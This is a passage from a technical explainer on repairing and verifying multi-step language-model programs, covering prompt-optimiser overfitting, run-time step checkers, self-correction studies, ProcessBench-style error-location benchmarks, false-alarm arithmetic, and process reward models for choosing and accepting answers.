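GEPA outperformed MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%. A successor to GEPA, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), revises several prompts at once and does less validation. It improved on the original program by up to 11.22 percentage points with 20 full validation runs, compared with GEPA's 30.

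GEPA usually rewrites the instructions for each part of a task without changing how the task is divided. This can still repair a faulty hand-off between parts, for example by telling a selection call to always include the number of arms. But rewriting instructions can't add a call that fetches a second paragraph. A method must be able to edit the program's code to do that.

### Whether the repair holds on new cases

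A repair can work on the development cases, the ones the developer used to find and test it, and fail on new ones. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody writes an answer into a prompt. Suppose a program is right 60% of the time, and a developer tries ten changes that have no effect on its accuracy, scoring each on 20 questions. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 76% on average, so the developer will keep that change and believe it helped.

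Something like this happened when Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used it to rewrite the two prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They had 24 training questions, 24 validation questions and 500 test questions, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether the answer was correct and how well the citations supported the report. The best prompts scored 0.202 higher than the originals on the validation questions, but only 0.079 higher on the test questions, rising from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more runs gave test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the improvement was real, but in the first run the validation gain was 2.6 times the test gain.

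Noisy selection, as in the example above, is a likelier explanation than memorisation. GEPA chose the best of seven versions by their scores on 24 questions, and language models did part of the scoring, which added noise. Memorisation seemed plausible because nearly half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers and sources. But when Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on those same training questions, the gain was only 0.090, hardly more than on new topics. The memorised answers are also unlikely to have helped on the validation questions, which covered other topics.

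They also removed the memorised answers and tested the general rules that remained, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test questions, these rules achieved about 57% of the total gain. Lumer and colleagues conclude that a developer who wrote such rules by hand would get most of the benefit. That conclusion goes too far, because the rules came from GEPA's prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer would have thought of them. The gain from the rules alone was also too small, with only 100 questions, to rule out chance.

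The kind of feedback the second model gets about a failure seems to matter a lot. Normally it received separate comments on whether each link worked, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. When it received a single number instead, the average effect on new topics went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. It could still read the traces, so the traces alone were apparently not enough for it to work out what to fix. There were only two runs of each kind, though. The comments were also about the finished report, so this is not evidence for feedback on individual steps.

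*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) examines what happens when new tasks arrive after the repair. GEPA raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5.5 from 62.5% to 70.8% on a set of hard command-line tasks. With new tasks added, the repaired agent solved 54.5% of the larger set, compared with 56.8% for the original agent.

That difference is tiny. The percentages are consistent with a total of 44 runs, in which case the repaired agent had one fewer success than the original. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks.

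Two methods that could edit the agent's code did better on the larger set. Meta Harness reached 68.2% after fixing how the agent detects that a command has finished. RELAI-VCL reached 72.7% after adding a stage that classifies the task and a check before the agent can declare it done. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, who work for the company that makes it, credit this rule for its success. The experiment can't isolate the rule's effect because the methods differ in other ways. Meta Harness had no such rule, and its first repair still carried over to new tasks, although a second round of repairs lowered its score to 59.1%.

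The repairs that carried over changed something that many tasks share, whereas a list of lessons about particular tasks leaves the underlying cause in place. In the trial example, a developer could add "this trial had three arms" to the prompt, but that fixes only one answer. An instruction never to assume the number of arms would be better, since it stops the model from making one up, but the program would then report that the answer is missing even though it is in the paper. To let the program answer, the developer has to change what the selection step passes on.

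A developer can tell these apart before release by collecting several failures that seem to have the same cause, designing the repair on some of them, and checking whether it also fixes the rest. The developer can also rerun the cases that used to succeed to see whether the repair broke anything.

### When a stronger model makes the decomposition unnecessary

Reppert and colleagues split the papers up partly because text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer, and a full paper often didn't fit. Their single-prompt test, which scored 69% and 30% on the placebo task, used only as much of the paper as fit. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of splitting the task from the harm of cutting the paper short.

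Current models can read a whole paper at once, so the large gains from better selection may have shrunk or disappeared. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions mostly helped the model make use of long text. Splitting can also reduce accuracy when the model could have managed without it. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering sub-questions in separate calls lowered accuracy by about four points compared with an ordinary chain of thought.

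However, a model that reasons well doesn't always divide a task well. In the games that Jin and colleagues used, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were worse at finding the unusual rules than models that answered without extended reasoning. When given a template for dividing the task, worked examples and a length limit, the reasoning models did better than the others in most of the games. These models date from early 2025, and the result may not hold for their successors.

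Developers can only know whether a decomposition still helps by testing it again whenever the model changes. They give the new model the whole task in a single call, on the same held-out cases, and compare the result with the full program's. Removing components one at a time is also worthwhile, since the new model may still need some but not others.

The decomposition can still be worth keeping even if the single call does as well. When Reppert and colleagues put the paper into one prompt, they could no longer tell which part the answer came from, so they couldn't easily check it. Asking the model to quote its source helps, but the model may have reached the answer some other way and found the quotation afterwards. A separate call that sees only the selected passages gives better evidence of where the answer came from, provided it couldn't have answered without them.

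## Catching errors while the model is working

A checker monitoring a live run has to decide whether to interrupt before the next step builds on a mistake. It has one unfinished trace and usually no correct answer to compare it with, whereas a developer repairing a program can spend days on its failed traces and rerun them at will.

### What a run-time check consists of

Checking after every step is the simplest schedule, but it requires a lot of checking in long agent runs, where some steps matter far more than others. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks such as scheduling and document work, lists points where an agent has to stop and verify, including when it works on files the user will see, handles schedules with hard constraints, or installs new skills. GPT-5.5 used its tools well on these tasks but tended to finish a plausible result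 before verifying details such as exact identifiers.

The checker also needs the right context. During a run it can't see later steps, so it usually gets the question and the trace so far. For maths, that may be more than it needs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes a checker that reads only the earlier statements on which a step depends, at most four in almost all the solutions studied. With that limit, checking 40 steps means reading no more than 160 statements, compared with 820 if the checker rereads everything each time (1 + 2 + … + 40). In the trial example, however, the checker needs the paper as well as the full trace.

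A flag can be a written verdict or a score below some threshold. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model scores the reasoning up to each step from 0 to 1, and the first score below 0.5 marks the error. A checker can also output a measure of its uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step ten times with fresh reasoning and computed the entropy of its verdicts, which is lowest when all ten agree and highest when they split evenly. When a wrong verdict was compared with a right one, the wrong one had higher entropy about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak to rely on alone, but it could help decide which steps to show a person.

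After flagging a step, the system can retry it, go back further, call a tool, ask a person or stop. The best response depends on where the error came from. If the system flags the line about two arms, retrying that line only gives the model another guess, whereas going back to the selection step could bring in the missing number. Zhou and Zhang's system sends the whole solution back to the model with the reasons it failed, and repeats this until the solution passes or the attempts run out.

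### Finding an error and correcting it

A model can fail to fix its own work because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't repair it. In 2023, two groups of researchers concluded that failing to notice errors was the main problem.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

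Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that these came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the loop ends as soon as the answer is right, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and each extra round gives it another chance to correct a mistake. With this rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the maths problems and GPT-3.5's to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. A live system can't use the rule when it has no access to the correct answer.

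Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words, and labelled the first mistake in each. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding these mistakes, but even with its best method it was right only 52.9% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly.

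To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake and used a procedure called backtracking:

1. The model writes a trace, always choosing the likeliest next word.
2. The program discards the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. The model writes up to eight replacements for that step, with some randomness, and the program keeps one that differs from the original.
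4. The model continues from the new step to a new answer.

Depending on the task, restarting from the location of the error fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped, but part of the gain came from trying again. Saying that models "can correct" their errors is generous, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

Backtracking spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right, so whether it raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right to begin with. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, it fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. Backtracking lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 87%, though this threshold is rough because the 6.7%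 is only 3 of 45 traces.

### Whether current models still have this weakness

Models that reason at length before answering are much better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gave the same five tasks to several of these models, including OpenAI's o3. The table compares o3's results with GPT-4's from 2023.

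| Task | GPT-4, one look at the whole trace | GPT-4, best method | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17% | 44% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 44% | 64% |

The comparison by von Recum and colleagues uses only the first column of GPT-4 scores, which exaggerates the progress on some tasks. GPT-4 had already reached 91% on shuffled objects when it reasoned about each step separately. But o3 beat GPT-4's best method on every task, by a wide margin on brackets and arithmetic. Tyen and colleagues had estimated from simulations of less accurate checkers that backtracking becomes effective on most tasks once a checker finds the right step 60% to 70% of the time. o3 is well above that range on four of the tasks and within it on word sorting.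 Newer models probably do better.

The same group tested whether reasoning models recover from errors without help. They interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning, inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and had each model continue eight times. In most cases at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early disturbances did more damage. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt such as "wait", and accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning to remove such doubts. Some irrelevant or misleading insertions also made the reasoning more than three times as long.

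This looks very different from 2023, when models left to themselves made their answers worse. However, all nine models had already solved these problems, and the errors were planted. A model may find its own error harder to notice, because whatever made the step seem right the first time is still there. Jia and Mu's models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the planted mistake, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model noticed it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families respond to signs of uncertainty inserted into their reasoning but fail to monitor themselves as they work.

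The 2023 result is therefore out of date for locating errors in a finished trace. It is less certain how well a current model catches its own natural errors. Von Recum and colleagues did not repeat the test by Huang and colleagues in which a model reviews its finished answer.

### ProcessBench and its successors

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of locating errors. It contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step in each or judged the whole solution correct. A checker has to identify the step the experts marked, or report that there is no error if they found none.

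The score combines two accuracies. *E* is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the exact step, and *S* is the share of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2 × *E* × *S* ÷ (*E* + *S*)

The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of sound solutions a checker passes and the percentage of errors it locates, so it is closer to the lower of the two than a simple average would be. A checker that passes everything scores 0, and one that passes 90% of sound solutions and locates 50% of errors scores 64, compared with a simple average of 70.

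In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Two years later, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, with a reference solution supplied. Opus 5.5 found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones, which gives a score of 90.6. On the same two parts, o1-mini had scored 93.2 and 88.9 without a reference solution. Opus 5.5 is surely the better checker, so these parts probably leave little room for higher scores. Much of its remaining disagreement with the labels seems to be about exactly where an error starts, since it was within one step of the label in 94 of the 100 flawed solutions.

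A high score on ProcessBench leaves a lot open about run-time checking:

- The solutions are short, averaging 5 to 9 steps.
- The checker reads the finished solution, including steps that a live checker could not have seen yet.
- About 65% of the solutions are flawed, so the score says little about how many alarms would be genuine in a system that is usually right.
- Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.
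- Nothing in the test measures whether a retry would have helped. In the hardest part, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct answer contained an error, so even a correct flag could interrupt a run that was going to end well.

Later tests use harder problems and solutions from stronger models. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent over 500 hours labelling 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked for the first wrong step, and 75.7 when it judged every step and the first one it rejected was taken as its answer. Weaker checkers passed nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score steps, dropped from 78.3 to 37.3.

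By May 2026, GPT-5.4 mini could find about 90% of the wrong steps in the same solutions, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). That figure doesn't account for false alarms, so it can't be compared with GPT-5's score. Models still had difficulty checking more advanced proofs that summer. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of sound proofs and rejected 73.3% of flawed ones. The rejection figure fell to 55.1% when the model also had to agree with experts on what the error was and where it occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the sound proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

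Outside maths, checkers can do very well if they have clear criteria and can look for evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that judged finished agent runs against 2,586 criteria, some about how the agent worked and most about the result. Judging by its error counts, the checker missed about 3% of the failures and wrongly failed about 2% of the criteria that the agents had met when it used GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. Each criterion cost about 12 cents to check, compared with about 2 cents using Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was slightly less accurate. A live checker often has no such list of criteria, and it has to judge incomplete work.

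### How false alarms add up

If its mistakes are independent, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will raise at least one false alarm in about 55% of sound 40-step traces (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). To reduce that to 5% of traces, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.13% of steps.

Most interruptions may then be unnecessary. If 10 of every 100 runs contain an error, the checker interrupts about 50 of the 90 sound runs and at most 10 flawed ones, so more than 80% of the interrupted runs are sound.

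A model that wrongly flags few short traces can still wrongly flag many long ones. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 3% of the sound solutions in the parts of ProcessBench it was tested on. Those solutions averaged between five and six steps. At the same rate per step, it would wrongly flag about 20% of sound 40-step traces. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three false flags.

A checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly flags a certain notation, it may do so every time the notation appears, so the false flags are concentrated in fewer traces. In the extreme case, a checker that flags either every step of a sound trace or none would disturb only 2% of traces. But more checks do seem to cause more false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues switched from checking each trace once to checking every step, the models wrongly flagged many more sound traces, and even more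 when they reasoned before each verdict.

The system could run a second check on each flagged step and act only if both checks agree. If the checks were independent, the false-flag rate would drop from 2% to 0.04% per step, and only 1.6% of sound 40-step traces would trigger an alarm. A checker that catches 85% of errors would then catch only 72%. But repeated checks by the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was hardly better than a single check. Letting the model think for longer raised its score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

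### Setting the threshold and the size of a step

Making a checker stricter helps it catch more errors but also makes it reject more sound work. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* by altering the internal state of models used as checkers. These checkers wrote a paragraph about each step, and their tendency to accept or reject the step was already detectable in their internal state just before the paragraph began. To make a checker stricter, the researchers subtracted its average state before wrong acceptances from its average state before correct rejections, then added the difference to its state during new checks.

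They reduced the conflict by first estimating whether the whole solution was likely to be sound, then making the checker more lenient or stricter accordingly. That estimate used the finished solution, so a live checker would need an estimate that works on partial solutions.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a step is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, *c* the cost of responding to a flag, and *r* the chance that the response fixes a real error. Responding is worthwhile when

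*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

Suppose an error that gets through costs $20. If a retry costs 10 cents and fixes half of all errors, it is worthwhile whenever *p*, the chance that the run contains an error, is above 1%. If asking a person costs $5 and fixes 90% of errors, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 28%, and better than a retry only above about 61%. Retries can also ruin sound runs, as they did in Tyen and colleagues' experiment. If a retry ruins 2% of sound runs, the threshold for retrying rises from 1% to about 5%.

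Setting the threshold at 0.5, or choosing it to maximise a benchmark score, ignores all of this. The calculation also requires scores that are accurate as probabilities. Raw accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's usefulness. In Ye and colleagues' sample, 11.2% of the steps were wrong, and their checker judged about 79% of the steps correctly. Accepting every step would have been right 89% of the time but would have caught no errors.

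Judging work in larger blocks gives a checker fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of the sound items it judges, checking 40 lines in eight blocks of five instead of one at a time cuts the share of sound traces with a false alarm from 55% to 15%. This estimate is optimistic because a longer block contains more that the checker could wrongly flag. If its false-flag rate rises in proportion to block length, almost all of the gain disappears. With blocks of five, the model also writes two more lines on average between making an error and reaching the next check, and a retry has to redo the whole block. Larger blocks therefore work best when steps use few resources and are easy to redo or undo.

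### Mistakes that the model and the checker share

Changing the threshold does little good if the checker makes the same mistake as the model. In the trial example, a checker that reads the same paragraph as the second call may also assume two arms, since most trials it has seen probably had two. Suppose a checker catches 85% of ordinary errors and none of the shared ones. If 30% of the errors are shared, it catches about 60% overall, and adding a second copy of the same checker won't help with the shared errors.

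Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which checkers were too lenient towards their own work and that of related models, and weak checkers overrated solutions by stronger models. In an example from their paper, a solution simplified *x* − 16 + 100 − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the checker repeated the mistake rather than redoing the sum.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from using the same model to solve and to check. When Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own and each other's olympiad solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so those errors may just have been subtler.

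A checker that uses different information or a different method is less likely to share the model's mistakes. Zhou and Zhang's checker, which can call an algebra system and a logic solver, was right 95.7% of the time about whether solutions by the model DeepSeek-V3 contained errors, compared with 89.5% for a language model without the tools. DeepSeek-V3 got 89.5% of its answers right, so a checker that accepted everything would have done about as well as the one without tools. The tools may therefore have mattered more than the difference between the two scores suggests. In the trial example, though, an algebra system would only confirm that 120/2 is 60.

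Programs that models write as checks can themselves be faulty. In one *VerifierBench* (2026) example, an agent had to change a user's location without changing the name or email. GPT-5.6 Sol's program rejected all six correct cases because it couldn't parse the user's profile. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six, but also 12 of 18 flawed cases, because it didn't properly check that the name and email were unchanged. A fault like this affects every run, but a developer can find it before release by testing the program on cases known to be correct or flawed.

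### Where to place a limited number of checks

If a person has to make the checks, a long run may get only a few. *The Critical Horizon* works out where to put them for the related problem of learning from many runs whether a particular step tends to go wrong. In its model, a run passes through *H* stages, and each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. At most η*ᵈ* of the difference survives *d* stages, so the number of runs needed to detect a bad step *d* stages before the outcome grows at least as fast as 1/η*ᵈ*.

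A check partway through shortens that distance because the learner can compare the step with the next check's result instead of the final outcome. The hardest step to evaluate is then the first one in the longest stretch without a check. If every stage blurs the difference equally, even spacing is best, and *m* checks reduce the longest stretch to *H*/(*m* + 1) stages, rounded up.

For example, three checks in a 40-step run should go at steps 10, 20 and 30, so that no stretch without a check is longer than 10 steps. Checks at steps 5, 10 and 15 would leave a stretch of 25 steps. With η = 0.9, the minimum number of runs needed for the hardest step would be almost five times as high as with even spacing.

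If some stages blur the difference more than others, the method works forwards from the start, placing each check as late as possible while keeping the total information lost since the previous check below a limit. That limit depends on how many runs are available. The checks end up closest together where information is lost fastest.

The proof assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state of the work, and that later stages treat good and bad work by the same rules. The basic version also assumes that the checks make no mistakes. Another assumption, that every stage loses some information about earlier ones, is questionable for language models because a model can go back to its first line at any time. The aim is to help with the step that is hardest to evaluate, which may not be the most important one.

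Stopping a single run is a different problem, because the checker can read a bad step directly instead of inferring it from outcomes. Evenly spaced checks still limit how many steps an error can affect before the next check. In the long failed runs of *LongRCA Bench*, a reliable check every ten steps would have avoided most of the wasted work.

Other evidence favours checking early, at least within a single chain of reasoning. Many of the errors in ProcessBench occur in the first few steps, and von Recum and colleagues found that early disturbances did the most damage. A late check may also come after the model has made the jump to an answer that Scalena and colleagues observed, when changes to the reasoning rarely affect the result. For an agent, the consequences of an action matter more than its position in the run. An agent about to send an email or delete a file needs a check at that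 point, even if it passed another check two steps earlier.

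## Deciding whether to trust the final answer

When a run is over, someone has to decide what to do with the answer. They can accept it and act on it, reject it as wrong, or abstain by leaving the question open or passing it to someone who can settle it. A system that has produced several answers to the same question can also choose among them.

Choosing the best of several answers to a question is easier than deciding whether to trust it. To choose well, a scorer only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones. If it gives the right answer 0.3 and the others 0.1, the choice is still correct. But to decide whether 0.3 is good enough to act on, a reader has to know how often answers with that score are right, on both easy and hard questions.

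### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace. To judge the whole trace, a developer has to combine those scores, commonly in one of three ways.

One way to combine step scores into a score for the whole trace is to multiply them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Another way is to take the minimum, which assumes that a trace is as good as its weakest step. Suppose one trace has 20 steps that each score 0.95, and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6. The short trace scores higher under the product (0.58 against 0.36), while the long one scores higher under the minimum (0.95 against 0.6). Lightman and colleagues noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. They tested both rules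 on 500 maths problems and solved 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems.

The third way is to use only the last step's score. It suits PRMs trained on rollouts, whose scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. Suppose one trace scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95 as the model works out a hard problem, and another scores 0.4 throughout. Using the minimum ranks the second trace higher, even though the first ends with an estimated 95% chance of being right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts. The product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements of each step by people or language models.

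Developers still use different rules to turn a PRM's step scores into one score for the answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of some PRMs and takes the minimum for others, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last score. A developer who changes the PRM should therefore test the rule again.

### Choosing from many solutions

The simplest way to choose among candidates is majority voting, which needs no scorer. The system returns the answer that most of its traces reached. In best-of-*N* selection, the system samples *N* traces, scores each one, and returns the answer from the trace with the highest score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a mixture of the two, in which the system adds up the scores of all traces that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

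In the trial example, suppose the system runs five times. In three runs, it assumes two arms and answers 90%, and the traces score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. In the other two, it finds the third arm and answers 85%, and the traces score 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting returns 90%. Best-of-five returns 85%, the answer from the highest-scoring trace. Weighted voting also returns 85%, because the scores for that answer add up to 1.7, compared with 1.6 for 90%.

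Lightman and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these methods in 2023. They first collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The annotators knew the final answer to each problem but had no worked solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first wrong step. The team mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM scored highly, since it must have misjudged at least one step in each.

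They then trained a PRM on these labels, starting from GPT-4. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts only whether the final answer is correct. Another version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's top choice was correct on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM clearly beat both. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

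The team also tested all three methods on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
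| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems. On hard problems most solutions are wrong, so voting tends to fail. For one trigonometry problem in the main test, only 0.1% of the samples were correct, or about two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Models trained with feedback on steps were still better at selecting solutions than those trained with feedback on outcomes.

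Sampling more solutions can also make the final answer less accurate, because each additional wrong solution might be the one the scorer ranks highest. If 10% of solutions are wrong and the scorer ranks 1 in 200 of those above every correct solution, the chance that a wrong solution is chosen is about 0.5% with 10 samples and about 60% with 1,860. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this on their easiest problems, where accuracy with the outcome reward model (ORM) fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while accuracy with the process reward model (PRM) did not.

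The PRM also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one per colour, and answered 1/6. The right answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from match the colour Alice moved.

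### Tool-using agents and newer models

The best way to combine scores can be very different for agents. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) wrote 485 tasks for *ToolComp* that require several dependent tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They trained a PRM and an ORM from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and used each to choose from 30 attempts at a task. When the attempts came from Llama-3.1-8B without further training, the PRM's choice was right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. When they came from a version fine-tuned on good traces, the PRM's choice was right 60.25% of the time, about 11 points more than the ORM's.

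That lead depended entirely on how Nath and colleagues combined the step scores. They took the maximum, so each trace was scored by its best step. With the average, the minimum or the product, the same PRM scored between 23% and 26%, about half the ORM's score. The minimum and the average penalised agents that made a bad call and then recovered. The maximum probably worked because the best step usually came late, and a promising step near the end suggests that the agent has found what it needed. The same rule would work badly for a maths proof, where a good step doesn't make up for a false one.

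The PRM was also more accurate when its input included the tool outputs, at 60.25% compared with 55.43% without them.

Newer results are mixed. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a small verifier trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts chose the right answer to 73.8% of maths problems when given 32 candidates and 79.0% when given 128. Qwen2.5-7B, without this training, fell from 53.0% to 51.0%, so more candidates helped only the trained verifier. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a PRM for medical questions was unreliable when it chose from 64 answers by itself, but weighting the votes by its scores slightly improved on majority voting. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, on logic problems, a PRM beat a majority vote over eight answers on average but fell well short of a perfect selector. All three experiments used small open models, and selection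 may work differently with the strongest models of late 2026, which make fewer and probably subtler mistakes.

### Why a good selector can be bad at finding errors

A scorer can choose answers well without locating the errors in the others. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested process reward models (PRMs) on both choosing answers and finding errors. In the first test, each PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem, with problems drawn from seven benchmarks. The second test measured each PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench.

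| Scorer | Right answer chosen from 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, labels from rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 7B PRM, labels from a language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM, labels from people | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| 72B ORM | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| 72B PRM, labels on which rollouts and a language model agreed | 69.3% | 78.3 |

Majority voting got 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have got 74.7%.

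The three smaller PRMs rank in opposite orders on selecting answers and finding errors. Zhang and colleagues emphasize this reversal, but the three are only one point apart on selection, which could easily be chance. The two large models are stronger evidence. A selection test would hardly have distinguished them, because they chose answers almost equally well, yet the PRM scored twice as high at finding errors.

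One reason is that selection counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is bad, so a strict PRM can do worse by rejecting such solutions. Another is that some PRMs mostly judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step received the lowest score, since that step most affects both the product and the minimum of the step scores. For four publicly available PRMs, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. These models had become more like ORMs, perhaps because their developers had tuned them on selection.

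Someone who only wants the best of eight answers can ignore this, but it becomes a problem if a developer sees a good selection score and uses the same PRM to interrupt live runs or decide which step to repair.

### How much an acceptance check helps

Selecting among solutions always produces an answer, whether or not it is correct. Even when the PRM ranked 1,860 solutions per problem, the top-ranked solution was wrong on 22% of problems, so a reader may still need a check that can reject an answer.

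Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 70% right. A checker reads the traces and flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The reader accepts every answer the checker doesn't flag.

- Of the 300 wrong answers, the checker flags 240 and lets 60 through.
- Of the 700 right answers, it flags 70 and lets 630 through.

The reader accepts 690 answers, of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 8.7%. The price is that 7% of all answers are right but rejected. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong answers, *d* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of right answers that it flags, then

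error among accepted answers = *w*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

Of the 310 flagged answers, 70 (about 23%) are right, so if someone can review them, abstaining is better than treating them all as wrong. Uesato and colleagues found that having their system abstain on the questions where its confidence was lowest greatly reduced its errors on the rest.

Whether an 8.7% chance of error is low enough depends on what is at stake. If acting on a right answer gains $10, acting on a wrong one loses $90 and abstaining costs nothing, accepting the answer makes money on average only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The check raised that probability from 70% to 91.3%, so the answer is just worth accepting.

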